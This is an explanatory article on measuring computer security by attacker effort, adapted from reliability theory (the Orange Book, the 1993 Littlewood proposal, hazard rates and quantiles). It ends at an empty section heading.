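# Measuring Computer Security by Attacker Effort: Reliability-Style Models from the 1990s to AI Safeguards

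## Reliability theory and the proposal to measure security the same way

An effort-based measure of computer security estimates how much work an attacker must do before an attack succeeds. The idea comes from reliability engineering, which predicts how long machines and programs run before they fail. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed similar measures for security, such as the average effort an attacker spends before the next break-in, or the probability that a system withstands an attack of a given size. Researchers then tested the idea by letting students attack working university systems, and others tried to calculate the effort from models. The approach never became standard practice, but it has returned with AI models, whose testers report the hours they spent trying to get past the safeguards that stop a model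 from giving harmful help.

### How engineers measure reliability

Nobody can predict the day on which one particular fuel pump will fail, but the share of pumps that fail within five years is fairly predictable. Reliability theory therefore treats the time to failure as a random quantity. Nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used the theory to set profitable rates, according to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The life distribution $F(t)$ is the probability that a new unit fails by time $t$. The reliability function $R(t) = 1 - F(t)$ is the probability that the unit is still working after that time. The hazard rate is

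$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{R(t)}$$

where $f(t)$ is the slope of $F(t)$. Dividing by $R(t)$ restricts the count to units that have lasted until $t$. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 units have failed and ten more fail in the next hour. Ten is 1% of the original thousand but 10% of the hundred survivors, and the hazard rate is the 10%. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for one instant and may change in the next.

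The fuel pump is NIST's own example. Its pumps follow a Weibull distribution, a common life distribution in which one parameter sets the shape of the curve and another the time scale:

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/8000)^{1.5}}$$

with $t$ in hours of use. A car that runs its pump 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours in five years, and $F(4000)$ is 0.298, so about 30% of pumps fail in that time. Because the exponent 1.5 is greater than 1, the hazard rises with age: a pump at 4,000 hours is a little over twice as likely to fail in the next hour as a pump at 800 hours.

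If the exponent were exactly 1, the hazard would not change. This is the exponential case, which security researchers later hoped to borrow. The reliability function becomes $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, the hazard rate is the constant $\lambda$, and the mean time to failure is $1/\lambda$. NIST's *Exponential*, another page of the handbook, uses $\lambda = 0.01$ per hour, for a mean time to failure of 100 hours. The probability of failure within those 100 hours is 0.632 rather than one half, because a few very long-lived units raise the mean. Half the units fail within 69 hours.

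A constant hazard also means that the past does not matter. The chance that a unit which has survived $s$ hours will survive $t$ more is

$$\frac{R(s+t)}{R(s)} = \frac{e^{-\lambda(s+t)}}{e^{-\lambda s}} = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and $s$ has dropped out. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a unit that has run for 500 hours has the same 90% chance of lasting another ten hours as a unit fresh from the box. The exponential is the only continuous distribution with this property, and it is very convenient: one number describes the whole curve. When the hazard rises or falls, two systems can share a mean time to failure and still behave quite differently in their first hours.

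Programs do not wear out, so it is less obvious that their failures are random. Software reliability researchers attribute the randomness to the inputs. A fault makes the program give unacceptable results on some set of inputs, and the program fails when it receives one of them. Nobody knows which inputs will come next, or which untried inputs will cause a failure. If each input has the same small probability of triggering a fault, independently of the others, the time to the next failure is approximately exponentially distributed. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that this holds even if inputs differ in how likely they are to cause a failure and depend on one another to a limited extent, as long as the probability of failure does not drift over time.

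A reliability figure applies to a system under a particular usage profile, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs reach the system in use. For example, a billing program might fail on every invoice with a negative total. Such invoices make up one in 10,000 at one shop and one in 500 at another. After 1,000 invoices, the first shop has about a 90% chance of having seen no failure and the second about 14%, although both run the same program with the same fault.

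### What a security rating meant around 1990

Security had grades instead of figures like these. The main set was the US Department of Defense's (1985) *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the government's shift at the time from funding its own research and systems to evaluating commercial products. The criteria gave manufacturers something to build towards and buyers a yardstick. The National Computer Security Center, in *The Rainbow Books*, called them a metric.

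The scale ran upwards from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Evaluators gave a D to any system that did not meet the requirements of a higher class. A C1 system had to make users identify themselves and let them control who shared their files. C2 added an audit trail that tied actions to individuals. Systems rated B1 or higher had to label data by sensitivity and enforce rules about who could read it, regardless of users' preferences. A1 also required the developer to formally verify the design. The requirements covered features, design, documentation and testing, but no class included an estimate of how often its systems would be breached.

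The evaluators did attack the products, and the department set minimum hours for it. In division C, a team of at least two people had to devise at least five tests of its own and spend at least twenty hands-on hours. In division A, the minimum was twenty-five tests and fifty hours for each team member. These hours resemble a measure of attacker effort, but they were a requirement for the grade, the same for every product in a division. The grade included no estimate of how much longer another team would need to break in.

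The department acknowledged that no test procedure for something as complex as a computer system could be exhaustive, so a later penetration attempt might always succeed. It therefore kept systems whose security had been added to an existing design in the lower classes and reserved the higher ones for designs simple enough to analyse. This was sensible, but it assessed the design without estimating how likely a later attack was to succeed. Product evaluation also left out the particular site and mission, which a separate certification process considered. To a reliability engineer, the evaluation was incomplete because it lacked a usage profile.

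Littlewood and colleagues accepted that the factors behind the grades might well make systems more secure. They objected that nobody could infer from a grade how a system would actually behave, or even be sure that a B2 system would resist attack better than a C2 system. The criticism is sound, though the Orange Book's stated purpose was to express a degree of trust, not a breach rate. Littlewood and colleagues thought belief about security was the right thing to express, and they wanted to put numbers on it.

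Theodore Lee, one of the original architects of the Orange Book, had already tried to add probabilities to security levels in *Statistical Models of Trust* (Lee, 1989). According to Littlewood and colleagues, he defined the probability that a system at one security level allows a breach of information at a given classification under a given level of threat. He expressed the ranking of the levels as inequalities between these probability functions, and added probability distributions for the damage that a leak would cause. He used the model to draw conclusions about where the greatest risks lay and how the levels of combined systems add up.

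Littlewood and colleagues called the independence assumptions suspect and the analysis seriously flawed in other respects, without going into detail. Independence matters in any model that combines parts. Two barriers that each stop 90% of attacks will together let through 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if the same attacks get past both. A further difficulty is that inequalities between levels assume the ranking that the 1993 group said nobody could take for granted.

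### The 1993 proposal

Most of the nine people behind the proposal worked on software reliability at City University in London, with others at Newcastle, York and Royal Holloway. They did the work within Predictably Dependable Computing Systems (PDCS), a European research programme on building computer systems with predictable dependability. The first project ran from May 1989 to March 1992, according to the preface of the project's book, reproduced by the bookseller Powell's. Its successor, PDCS2, ran from August 1992 to October 1995 and was worth a total of 1.9 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro), according to the Centre for Software Reliability's *PDCS* page.

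Security was a small and uncertain part of PDCS2. According to the project's description on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the reliability modelling was nearly ready for industry to exploit, while the security modelling was "very exploratory in nature" and meant to establish whether such modelling could be made practicable.

Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure operational security, meaning how well a system in use resists breaches under stated conditions of attack. To build the measure, they looked for a security counterpart to each term in reliability theory.

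| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Failure | Breach |
| Usage environment | Attackers and their behaviour, together with ordinary use |
| Time | Attacker effort |
| Time to next failure | Effort to next breach |
| Reliability function, $R(t)$ | Security function, $R(e)$ |
| Rate of occurrence of failures | Rate of occurrence of breaches |

A breach is an event in which the system departs from its security requirements. Littlewood and colleagues chose "requirements" over "policy" because a written policy can be wrong. An event that nobody had thought to forbid can still count as a breach afterwards if users could reasonably have expected the system to prevent it. They also drew the system's boundary widely, so eavesdropping on public traffic, bribing an employee, and tampering with a design before the system exists all count as attacks. The table also replaces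 time with effort, which they called the most difficult of the analogies.

Vulnerabilities are a kind of fault, and faults can arise by accident or by intent. So can the events that set them off. The result is four combinations:

| | Accidental failure | Intentional failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental fault** | A programming slip exposes data during ordinary use | An attacker finds the slip and exploits it |
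| **Intentional fault** | A planted weakness, or a known shortcut left in for speed, gives way with nobody attacking | An attacker uses a weakness that someone planted |

Reliability theory was developed for the top left cell. Littlewood and colleagues thought its existing methods would also work for the other kind of accidental breach, since nobody is trying to cause it. The hardest case is an attacker who uses a deliberately planted weakness. It might be possible to model how such a weakness gets into a system, but modelling how someone later triggers it looked difficult, and they suggested separately estimating the probability that a system contains no malicious vulnerability. Their own mathematics leaves out planted backdoors but covers a large part of computer security, including attackers who exploit accidental weaknesses and those who exploit weaknesses that designers accepted as a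 trade-off, for example between security and efficiency.

The analogy is weakest for the usage environment. A software engineer can in principle list every input a program might receive, even if the list is impossibly long in practice. It is not clear that anyone can list every attack, because attackers try to invent new ones. Attackers also abandon lines of attack that have stopped yielding results, so the usage profile keeps changing. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security would never have the fixed profile that reliability calculations assume.

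They then partly withdrew the objection. To a system's owner, an input that a clever attacker invents looks much like an unforeseen input that arises naturally. They wrote that such considerations might leave the case for probability intact and only call for care over the details. This is a fair reply, but it supports the use of probability in general, not any particular formula. Deswarte and Kaâniche were blunter about the standard formulas in *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, a set of slides from the Toulouse laboratory that was also a PDCS partner. They rated models of independent random failures as fine for physical hardware faults, roughly acceptable for most software bugs, and not acceptable for attacks or malicious design faults.

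Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems of modest security, because only data could settle such questions. Much of the money for security research came from national security agencies, which were interested in systems that must hardly ever fail. Reliability research had met the same demand for safety-critical software. Attempts to evaluate ultra-high reliability had been "notably unsuccessful", while evaluating more modest levels had gone well.

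If a system is breached on average once in every 100 hours of attack, a study with 1,000 hours of attack will see about ten breaches, enough to learn something about how they are distributed. If the average is once in 100,000 hours, the same study has a 99% chance of seeing none, and it would probably also see none if the average were once in ten million hours. Studying weak systems avoids this problem, but the results may not carry over to strong ones, whose remaining vulnerabilities may be of another kind.

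Littlewood and colleagues described the work as "somewhat tentative" and said that one of their main purposes was to invite discussion. They asked security practitioners to write in with their views, and concluded that they were far from a theory that could assign a number to a particular system. Some of them were already running a pilot experiment with "tame" attackers. A year later, *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) restated the proposal and briefly described the experiment.

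## Attacker effort in place of time

Reliability theory usually assumes that a system in use, such as a fuel pump, can fail at any moment, because its faults are always present and ordinary use may trigger them. A deliberate breach also requires someone to attempt it, so a computer that nobody attacks can run forever without one. Littlewood and colleagues based their case for measuring effort instead of time on this difference. For example, a server that has spent ten years on an isolated network without a break-in could have excellent security or no security.

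Reliability engineers had already met a milder version of the problem, because a program cannot fail while it is not running. *Software Reliability Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes execution time, the processor time a program uses; clock time, which runs from the start of a run to its end; and ordinary calendar time. If a payroll program uses one hour of processor time a month, a year without failure covers only twelve hours of execution. Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, estimated how much execution time a project would need for testing to reach a chosen mean time to failure, then related execution time to calendar time so that managers could draw up a schedule.

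The protection system of a nuclear reactor acts only on demand, so its reliability should be measured per demand rather than over time. If it fails on one demand in 1,000, a plant that calls on it once a year can expect a failure every 1,000 years on average, while a plant with identical equipment that calls on it ten times a year can expect one every century. Littlewood and colleagues argued that the frequency of demands should not affect how the protection system is judged, although it does affect the safety of the plant.

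Each of these clocks counts whatever puts the system under stress. Calendar time works when the load is steady, as in some kinds of process control. In a deliberate attack, the stress comes from the attacker's work, so the clock should advance only while attackers are working. But it is an open question whether attackers' work can be added up on a single scale, as hours can.

### What counts as effort

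In the 1993 proposal, an attack is any expenditure of effort with malicious intent. The effort may simply be the attacker's time, which is rarely the same as the time that passes for the system's owner. More often it is a mixture that includes money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, their report on the pilot experiment with student attackers, listed education, skill and experience, along with time, money and other resources. They wanted a measure of effort such that the more someone invests in attacking a system, the greater the chance of a breach. The measure should also account for differences in ability, so that two people who spend the same effort on the same system have the same chance of success.

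A single measure of effort is hard to apply across different attackers and systems. Suppose that specialists take four hours on average to break into a system and beginners take forty. A specialist's hour must then count for ten of a beginner's. On another system with an obvious weakness, both groups might need half an hour, and the ten-to-one rate would be wrong. Olovsson and colleagues thought that later experiments on several differently configured systems might show how well an effort measure carries over from one to the next.

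The measure can also be circular. If researchers set the exchange rate by seeing who breaks in, more effort will go with more breaches on that system by definition. The rate is informative only if it predicts breaches on other systems.

Even a measure with the right basic property can have many different scales. Let $e$ be effort in attacker-hours, and suppose that the security function, the probability that the system is still unbreached after effort $e$, is $R(e) = e^{-\lambda e}$ (the $e$ at the base is the usual mathematical constant). The hazard rate is then the constant $\lambda$. Now suppose that an analyst prefers to measure effort as the square of the hours, $u = e^2$, on the view that later hours of an attack deserve more weight. More $u$ still means a greater chance of breach, so the new scale is just as acceptable. But the security function becomes $e^{-\lambda\sqrt{u}}$, and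 the hazard rate becomes

$$h(u) = \frac{\lambda}{2\sqrt{u}}$$

which falls as $u$ grows. The same attacks on the same system have a constant hazard on one scale and a falling hazard on the other. Reliability engineers seldom have this trouble, because everyone agrees what an hour is. A statement about the hazard of an attack needs a unit that people have agreed in advance, and the simplest candidate is an hour of work by attackers of similar skill. The pilot's organisers could not reduce their attackers' effort to one number, and later evaluators used rating tables and prices.

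### Study, planted code and bribes

Littlewood and colleagues also argued for measuring effort because it can cover attacks in which time spent on the target means little, such as those prepared on another machine. If an attacker studies her own copy of a program for forty hours and then spends ten minutes on the system she wants to enter, her time on the target is ten minutes, but her effort includes the forty hours as well.

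This is better, but the owner cannot see the forty hours and has to guess at them. The attacker's study may also help her against every other system that runs the program. If analysts count the forty hours toward each of a hundred targets, they will record 4,000 hours of study when she did forty. If they count the study only toward the first target, the other ninety-nine will each seem to have taken ten minutes to break into. Littlewood and colleagues did not propose a way to divide such effort among targets.

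With a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful function, the work comes even earlier. The attacker spends her effort planting it before the operational system exists, and needs hardly any to trigger it later. Hours of use are therefore meaningless as a measure of this attack, whereas effort can include the months it might take to get a person into the right job. The difficulty is that the finished system has two very different levels of resistance, since it may resist strangers for hundreds of hours but the person who planted the program for only a minute. Littlewood and colleagues suggested a separate estimate for planted weaknesses, which would describe the security of the development process.

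The bribe is the oddest of their cases. Its chance of success depends on its size, so it is reasonable to call the money effort, but the attacker spends it in an instant. The security function still makes sense, since $R(50{,}000)$ is the probability that an employee would refuse £50,000. The hazard rate, however, loses its usual meaning. A machine that runs for a hundred hours must survive each ten-hour period to reach the next, but an employee offered £50,000 has not already resisted smaller amounts. Nor is the offer equivalent to five offers of £10,000, which would give the employee five chances to report them. Effort therefore covers more kinds of attack than time does, but some of the mathematics of reliability no longer applies.

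### From effort back to calendar time

A system's owner usually wants to know whether it will get through the next year without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that the answer depends on two random processes, an arrangement that statisticians call doubly stochastic. Breaches occur at random as effort accumulates, and effort accumulates at random as time passes. If $X(t)$ is the total effort that attackers have spent by time $t$, then

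$$P(\text{no breach by time } t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X(t))\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the amounts of effort that attackers might spend.

Consider a system with a constant hazard and a mean effort to breach of 200 attacker-hours. If attackers spend five hours a week on it, they will spend 260 hours in a year, and the chance of a year without a breach is

$$e^{-260/200} = e^{-1.3} \approx 0.27$$

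or 27%. At fifty hours a week the total is 2,600 hours, and the chance is $e^{-13}$, about two in a million. The system is the same in both cases.

The owner usually does not know how much attack to expect. Suppose he thinks five hours a week and fifty hours a week are equally likely. His chance of a year without a breach is the average of the two cases, about 14%, and nearly all of that comes from the five-hour case. If he averaged the effort first, he would get 27.5 hours a week, or 1,430 hours a year, and a chance of less than 0.1%. A single best guess at the amount of attack can therefore give a badly wrong answer, even when the figure for the system is exactly right.

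The owner also needs an estimate of attack over time to combine deliberate breaches with accidental ones, which depend on time. If accidents alone cause a breach every two years on average, independently of attackers, the 27% falls to about 17%.

Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless considered breaches only as a function of effort. This was partly because information about attackers' effort over time is hard to get and varies with the application and its surroundings. Their main reason was that they thought it natural to treat security as an attribute of the system, its ability to resist a specified amount of attack, and unnatural to average over all the attack that might come. Averaging would make a school's server count as more secure than an identical one at a bank, because fewer people want to break into the school's. This is the same argument as the one about the reactor protection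 system. It is a good argument for anyone comparing products, but it is less helpful to the bank, which still has to estimate how much attack to expect.

Attacker effort also does not capture every effect of a system's environment. For example, the behavior of legitimate users may make a system easier to breach with the same effort. An effort figure, like a reliability figure, therefore holds only for a stated environment.

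Other researchers later used honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers, to study how attacks arrive over time. In *Empirical analysis and statistical modeling of attack processes based on honeypots* (2007), they looked for distributions that would fit the times between attacks on their five busiest platforms. Most source addresses appeared only a few times, while a few returned repeatedly, one of them 183 times.

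*Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks* (2016) studied hourly attack counts on 166 decoy targets over five periods. If attacks arrived independently at a steady average rate, the variance of the hourly counts would equal their mean. The variance was at least 3.5 times the mean for every target in every period. This supports the view that calendar time is a poor measure of how much attack a system faces. The study does not supply the missing estimate of effort, because it counted attacks, and an automated probe can count for as much as a week of patient work.

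### The work factor of a cipher

Cryptographers were measuring protection by effort long before 1993. Littlewood and colleagues mentioned the common practice of comparing the cost of getting at encrypted data with the data's value to the attacker. The effort needed to defeat a protection is called its work factor, and for a cipher it can be calculated by counting the possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys until one works. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and on average she will have to try half of them. At a trillion keys a second, this would take about five billion billion years.

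In NIST's glossary, an algorithm has a *security strength* of $S$ bits if breaking it takes roughly $2^S$ basic operations. This measure also covers attacks that use shortcuts. Breaking an algorithm with 112 bits of strength takes about four billion times as much work as breaking one with 80 bits. NIST notes in its key management guidance that 80 bits is no longer enough. If nobody has found a better method, an algorithm with 80 bits of strength takes as many operations to break as it ever did, but computers have become cheaper and attackers can afford more operations. This resembles the separation in the 1993 proposal, because the figure for the algorithm stays the same while the amount of attack changes.

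The operations in a key search can be counted because they are alike and the attacker knows what they are. A trial of a key counts the same on any machine, so ten machines work ten times as fast as one. Someone trying to break into an office network does not know the steps in advance. She may be looking for a programming mistake without knowing whether it exists, and nobody can calculate how long the search will take. Nor can anyone say in advance how many hours of a beginner's work equal one good idea from an expert, or whether a second attacker would halve the time or repeat the first one's failures.

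Even a cipher's work factor describes only the known methods of attack, so it falls if someone discovers a better method, though the cipher has not changed. It also leaves out ways around the cipher, such as bribing the person who holds the key. One of NIST's definitions covers a cryptographic mechanism as implemented, including ways to bypass its protection, and expresses the strength as the equivalent of a number of "basic operations of some sort". That wording reflects the difficulty, but the definition gives no way to convert a bribe into operations.

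### What an attacker gains

Comparing an attack's cost with the data's value brings in the attacker's reward, meaning what she gains or loses as she values it herself. Littlewood and colleagues gave money, revenge, curiosity and personal satisfaction as examples, and counted the consequences of being caught as a negative reward. Rewards influence whether she attacks at all. If a breach takes 200 hours on average and is worth £10,000 to her, she can expect £50 an hour before allowing for the risk of getting caught. If the owner improves the system so that a breach takes 1,000 hours on average, her expected return falls to £10 an hour, and she may well decide to spend her time on something else.

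The improvement therefore reduces the number of breaches that a given effort produces, and may also deter attackers from spending as much effort. Measuring security only for a fixed amount of effort leaves out this deterrence, so the owner will notice it only when he goes back to measuring over calendar time.

Littlewood and colleagues described three levels of model. The simplest counts breaches as effort accumulates. The second also gives each breach a reward of random size, so reading one person's mail and taking control of the whole server can count differently. The most general model also allows reward to grow between breaches. Each level is more realistic than the one before, but its data are harder to collect, because recognising a breach is easier than finding out what it was worth to the attacker.

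Their example of reward without a breach is an attacker who guesses passwords. There are $n$ possible passwords, and she tries them in random order without repeating any. After $m$ failures she has not broken in, and a count of breaches still stands at zero. But she has ruled out $m$ of the passwords, and her next guess will succeed with probability

$$\frac{1}{n-m}$$

She still needs $(n-m+1)/2$ guesses on average, including the successful one. With 10,000 possible passwords, that is about 5,000 guesses at the start and about 500 after 9,000 failures. If each guess costs five pence, starting from her list of failures would save another attacker £225 on average, so she could sell it. As $m$ approaches $n$, the value of the list approaches the value of the breach, because whoever holds it can get in almost for free.

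Even if the owner has noticed nothing wrong, he could destroy the list's value by choosing a new password at random, since the attacker would have to start again. So reward can disappear between breaches as well as build up, and an owner might take advantage of this by changing passwords on a schedule.

Littlewood and colleagues left rewards out of the rest of their mathematics because they thought modeling rewards required first understanding the breaches that produce them. In the pilot experiment, Olovsson and colleagues found reward no easier to quantify than effort, and none of the attacks that students reported brought a clearly continuous reward.

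### Attacker, owner and observer

Littlewood and colleagues thought a system should have at least two security functions, $R_a(e)$ for the attacker and $R_o(e)$ for the owner, because the two know different things. The attacker knows which attack she will try next but not whether it will work, while the owner may know exactly which attacks would work but not which ones are coming.

Suppose one of ten servers has a weakness. The attacker does not know which, so she gives her first attempt a 10% chance of success. The owner knows the weak server is an obscure one and believes attackers usually start with the mail server, so he puts the chance at 2%. Neither estimate is a mistake, because the attacker and the owner have different information.

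This makes sense under the Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability expresses a person's degree of belief given what that person knows. Littlewood and colleagues insisted that this interpretation was no less scientific than defining probability as a long-run frequency. But they also wanted to treat security as an attribute of the system, and a Bayesian figure depends partly on the person making the estimate. The two ideas are compatible if the system has some real ability to resist a specified attack and each person's probabilities are an estimate of it. In that case, a published figure for effort to breach should come with a statement of whose estimate it is and what they knew.

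The attacker and the owner may also disagree about which breaches have occurred, because the owner can miss a breach and the attacker can cause one without realising it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore represented the true security of a system during a test with an observer, whom they called God, who sees every breach, including those that both sides miss.

In practice, testers who keep good records could play part of this role. If attackers spend 1,000 hours in a test and cause ten breaches, of which the system's owner detects four, the owner would estimate one breach per 250 hours, when the true figure is one per 100. The testers' records would show that the owner detects only 40% of breaches. If the owner later detects two breaches in 1,000 hours of real attack, he can estimate that about five occurred. Littlewood and colleagues suggested a formal recalibration of this kind, provided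 that the owner could trust the test to represent real conditions. This is hard to ensure, because real attackers may try harder than testers to avoid notice, and the owner would then miss more than six breaches in ten.

A breach of a computer system is also seldom a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. A thief who steals £1,000 in cash gains what the victim loses. Littlewood and colleagues noted that the owner of stolen information usually still has it, though its value to him has changed. A thief might sell a hospital's patient records for £500 while the hospital spends £200,000 dealing with the consequences. Another attacker might look around out of curiosity, learn a great deal and cost the owner almost nothing. Olovsson and colleagues added that an attacker may value even legal activity, such as learning how a system works to prepare for a later attack,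 whereas the system's owner may count only illegal activity as a loss.

An owner therefore cannot use the attacker's reward as an estimate of his own loss. He needs to know his loss to decide how much protection to buy, and needs a rough estimate of her reward to predict whether she will attack. Records worth £500 may not interest professional thieves, but they may attract someone with a grudge who values the damage a breach does. Olovsson and colleagues expected each side to act on its own view of rewards and losses, and to revise that view with experience. An attacker who thinks the owner has noticed her may give up or change her methods, while an owner who has missed a breach has no reason to change anything.

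## The probability of a breach as effort grows

Whether the attacker or the owner makes the estimate, the unknown quantity is the effort that attackers will have spent when the next breach happens. Littlewood and colleagues called it $E$ and defined four functions of it, which match the reliability functions for time:

$$R(e) = P(E > e), \qquad F(e) = 1 - R(e), \qquad f(e) = F'(e), \qquad h(e) = \frac{f(e)}{R(e)}$$

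$R(e)$ is the security function and $h(e)$ is the hazard rate. If effort is measured in attacker-hours and $h(e)$ is 0.02, a system that has not been breached after $e$ hours of attack has about a 2% chance of being breached in the next hour. For separate attempts that take equal effort, the hazard is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed.

The hazard rate determines the whole security function:

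$$R(e) = \exp\left(-\int_0^e h(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the hazard that the system has faced so far. Fifty hours at 0.02 per hour and ten hours at 0.1 per hour both add up to 1, which leaves a 37% chance of no breach. Predicting the next thousand hours of attack from the first ten therefore requires knowing whether the hazard will stay constant, fall or rise.

### Constant hazard

The hazard is constant when many small, nearly independent chances of failure follow one another and do not drift. If each input to a program causes a failure with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ inputs without one is

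$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and 1,000 inputs, both sides come to 36.8%. The result barely changes if $p$ is 0.05% for half the inputs and 0.15% for the other half, as long as they arrive in mixed order. If all the riskier inputs arrive first, the hazard is three times as high for the first 500 inputs as for the rest, and the exponential formula no longer fits.

Some attacks come close to meeting the conditions for a constant hazard. An automated tool that sends random inputs to a server makes many attempts, each with about the same tiny chance of hitting a weakness. But Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the chance would stay constant across attempts for a person who thinks about what to try next.

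### Why the hazard might fall

They expected an attacker to start with whatever seems to offer the best chance of success for the effort it takes. For example, she may have one idea that takes an hour and has a 10% chance of working, and another that takes ten hours and has a 30% chance. If she tries the one-hour idea first, she will spend an average of 10 hours before she gets in or runs out of ideas, compared with 10.7 hours in the other order. Her chance of getting in is 37% either way, so she has good reason to begin with the quicker one.

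Suppose an attacker has three ideas, each taking one hour to try. She believes that their chances of success are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, and that they are independent.

| Hour | Chance that this attack works, if she gets this far | Probability that the breach happens in this hour | $R(e)$ at the end of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

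The second column is the hazard, which falls by a factor of ten in three hours. If she tried the same attacks in reverse order, $R(e)$ would go from 0.95 to 0.76 to 0.38 and the hazard would rise. The system and the attacks are the same in both cases, so the curves differ only because of the order she chose. A security function therefore describes a system together with a way of attacking it, which is awkward for the view that security is an attribute of the system.

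An owner watching a single attacker will probably also see the hazard fall as her effort grows. Littlewood and colleagues thought it would fall less steeply in his view if she tries attacks in a different order from the one he considers best. For example, if he knows that her favourite attack, which she tries first, cannot work, he puts the hazard at zero for the first hour.

Software under repair follows a similar pattern. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that faults causing frequent failures tend to show up first, so programmers remove those and leave the rarer ones. It cites Adams's 1984 analysis of problem reports on large IBM systems, in which a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. But a program's failure rate falls because somebody repairs it, whereas the attacker's hazard falls because she has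 used up her best ideas, even though the system has not changed.

The hazard can also fall because an observer learns about the system. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows the failure rate exactly, and that the exponential distribution describes a person's beliefs only if that person knows the rate. Suppose an owner thinks his system is equally likely to take an average of ten or a thousand attacker-hours to breach. In either case the hazard is constant, at 0.1 or 0.001 per hour, and his initial estimate is the average of the two, about 0.05. After fifty hours without a breach, he can be more than 99% sure that he has the stronger system, and his estimate drops to about 0.0017, even though the attackers are no more or less skilled than before.

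### Why it might rise

An attacker also learns how the system works from her own failed attempts, and perhaps from other people's. This should make her later attempts more likely to succeed, so Littlewood and colleagues expected learning to raise the hazard.

The hazard also rises for an attacker who works through a finite list, as it did for the one who guessed passwords. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, modelled a search through $T$ possible encryption keys in the same way. After $t$ tries, the chance that the attacker has found the right one is

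$$F(t) = \frac{t}{T}$$

The graph of $F$ is a straight line, so the hazard rises with effort. If the hazard were constant, $F$ would flatten as it approached 1.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that the two tendencies might cancel, leaving the exponential as a reasonable approximation. That would take some luck. If an attacker's three best ideas have initial chances of success of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, learning would have to double the second and quadruple the third to keep the hazard at 0.2. The hazard could just as well be low while she studies the system, rise once she understands it, and fall as her ideas run out. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged that the true hazard might neither rise steadily nor fall steadily, and left the question to experiment. Researchers who later had students attack systems claimed to find exponentially distributed times during one phase of an attack.

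### Many attackers in sequence

A public server may face hundreds of attackers, most of whom spend little effort and leave. Littlewood and colleagues argued that its owner could then be justified in assuming a constant hazard, even though each attacker's hazard falls as their effort grows.

For example, each attacker might spend three hours, with a 3%, 1% and 0.5% chance of a breach in successive hours, and then give up. The hazard falls during each attack, but the next attacker starts again at 3%, so the average over all attacker-hours stays at about 1.5% per hour. The chance of no breach is 40% after twenty attackers (sixty hours) and 16%, or 40% of 40%, after forty, so over many attackers it falls exponentially with total effort.

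The argument requires each attacker's chance of success to be independent of the others' results. If all forty attackers have the same three ideas and the system does not change, then once the first attacker fails, the other thirty-nine will fail too. Littlewood and colleagues recognised a version of this problem for attackers who work at the same time. Differences in how the attackers rank the possible attacks would obscure the fall in the hazard, but the owner would presumably expect the rankings to be correlated, and so would still see a falling hazard. The same correlation also weakens the case for the exponential when attackers come one after another.

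### When a breach never becomes certain

In the three-attack example, $R(e)$ drops to 0.38 and stays there, so the attacker has a 38% chance of never getting in, however long she continues with those attacks. Statisticians call such a distribution improper because the probabilities of the finite values of $E$ add up to less than 1. Littlewood and colleagues thought it plausibly described what an attacker would believe. They therefore saw it as an argument against the exponential distribution, under which a breach always happens eventually.

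The difference is large when someone extrapolates. An analyst who sees only the first hour, in which half of all attacks succeed, might fit an exponential with a median of one hour. That curve gives about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten hours, but the true figure is 38%.

An improper distribution also has no useful mean. The mean effort to breach is the area under the security function,

$$\mathbb{E}[E] = \int_0^\infty R(e)\,de$$

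and since $R(e)$ never drops below 0.38, every additional hour adds at least 0.38 to the area. The mean is infinite, even though the attacker runs out of ideas after three hours. Other averages are finite but answer different questions. Attackers who get in take 1.2 hours on average, a figure that omits everybody who failed. Attackers in general spend 1.9 hours before they get in or give up. Anyone who published either number as the mean effort to breach would be badly wrong.

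Quantiles avoid the problem. A quantile is the effort at which the chance of a breach reaches a chosen level. In the example, the chance reaches 50% after one hour and 60% after two, then levels off at 62% after three, so it never reaches 75%. A statement such as "a 50% chance within one hour, and at most 62% with these methods" describes the system much better than a mean.

Quantiles are useful even when the mean is finite, because attackers may settle for a modest chance of success. Gashi and colleagues studied an industrial motor controller that receives encrypted messages over three parallel channels and acts on the majority. To forge a command, an attacker needs the keys to two channels. She has to find only one key if all three channels share it, but two if the keys differ, which doubles her mean effort.

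If searching a fraction $\tau$ of the possible keys finds a single key with probability $\tau$, the same effort against two different keys succeeds with a probability of only about $\tau^2/2$. An attacker who wants a 20% chance of success therefore needs more than three times the effort that a single key would require, and for a 2% chance nearly ten times. For a chance of 50% or more, the factor is between 1.7 and 2. Different keys protect much more against an attacker who accepts a low chance of success than the mean effort suggests. Gashi and colleagues argued that an attacker might well go ahead with a 10% or 20% chance, or less if the target is valuable, so the owner of a valuable system should care most about the low quantiles.

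### Attackers who change their methods

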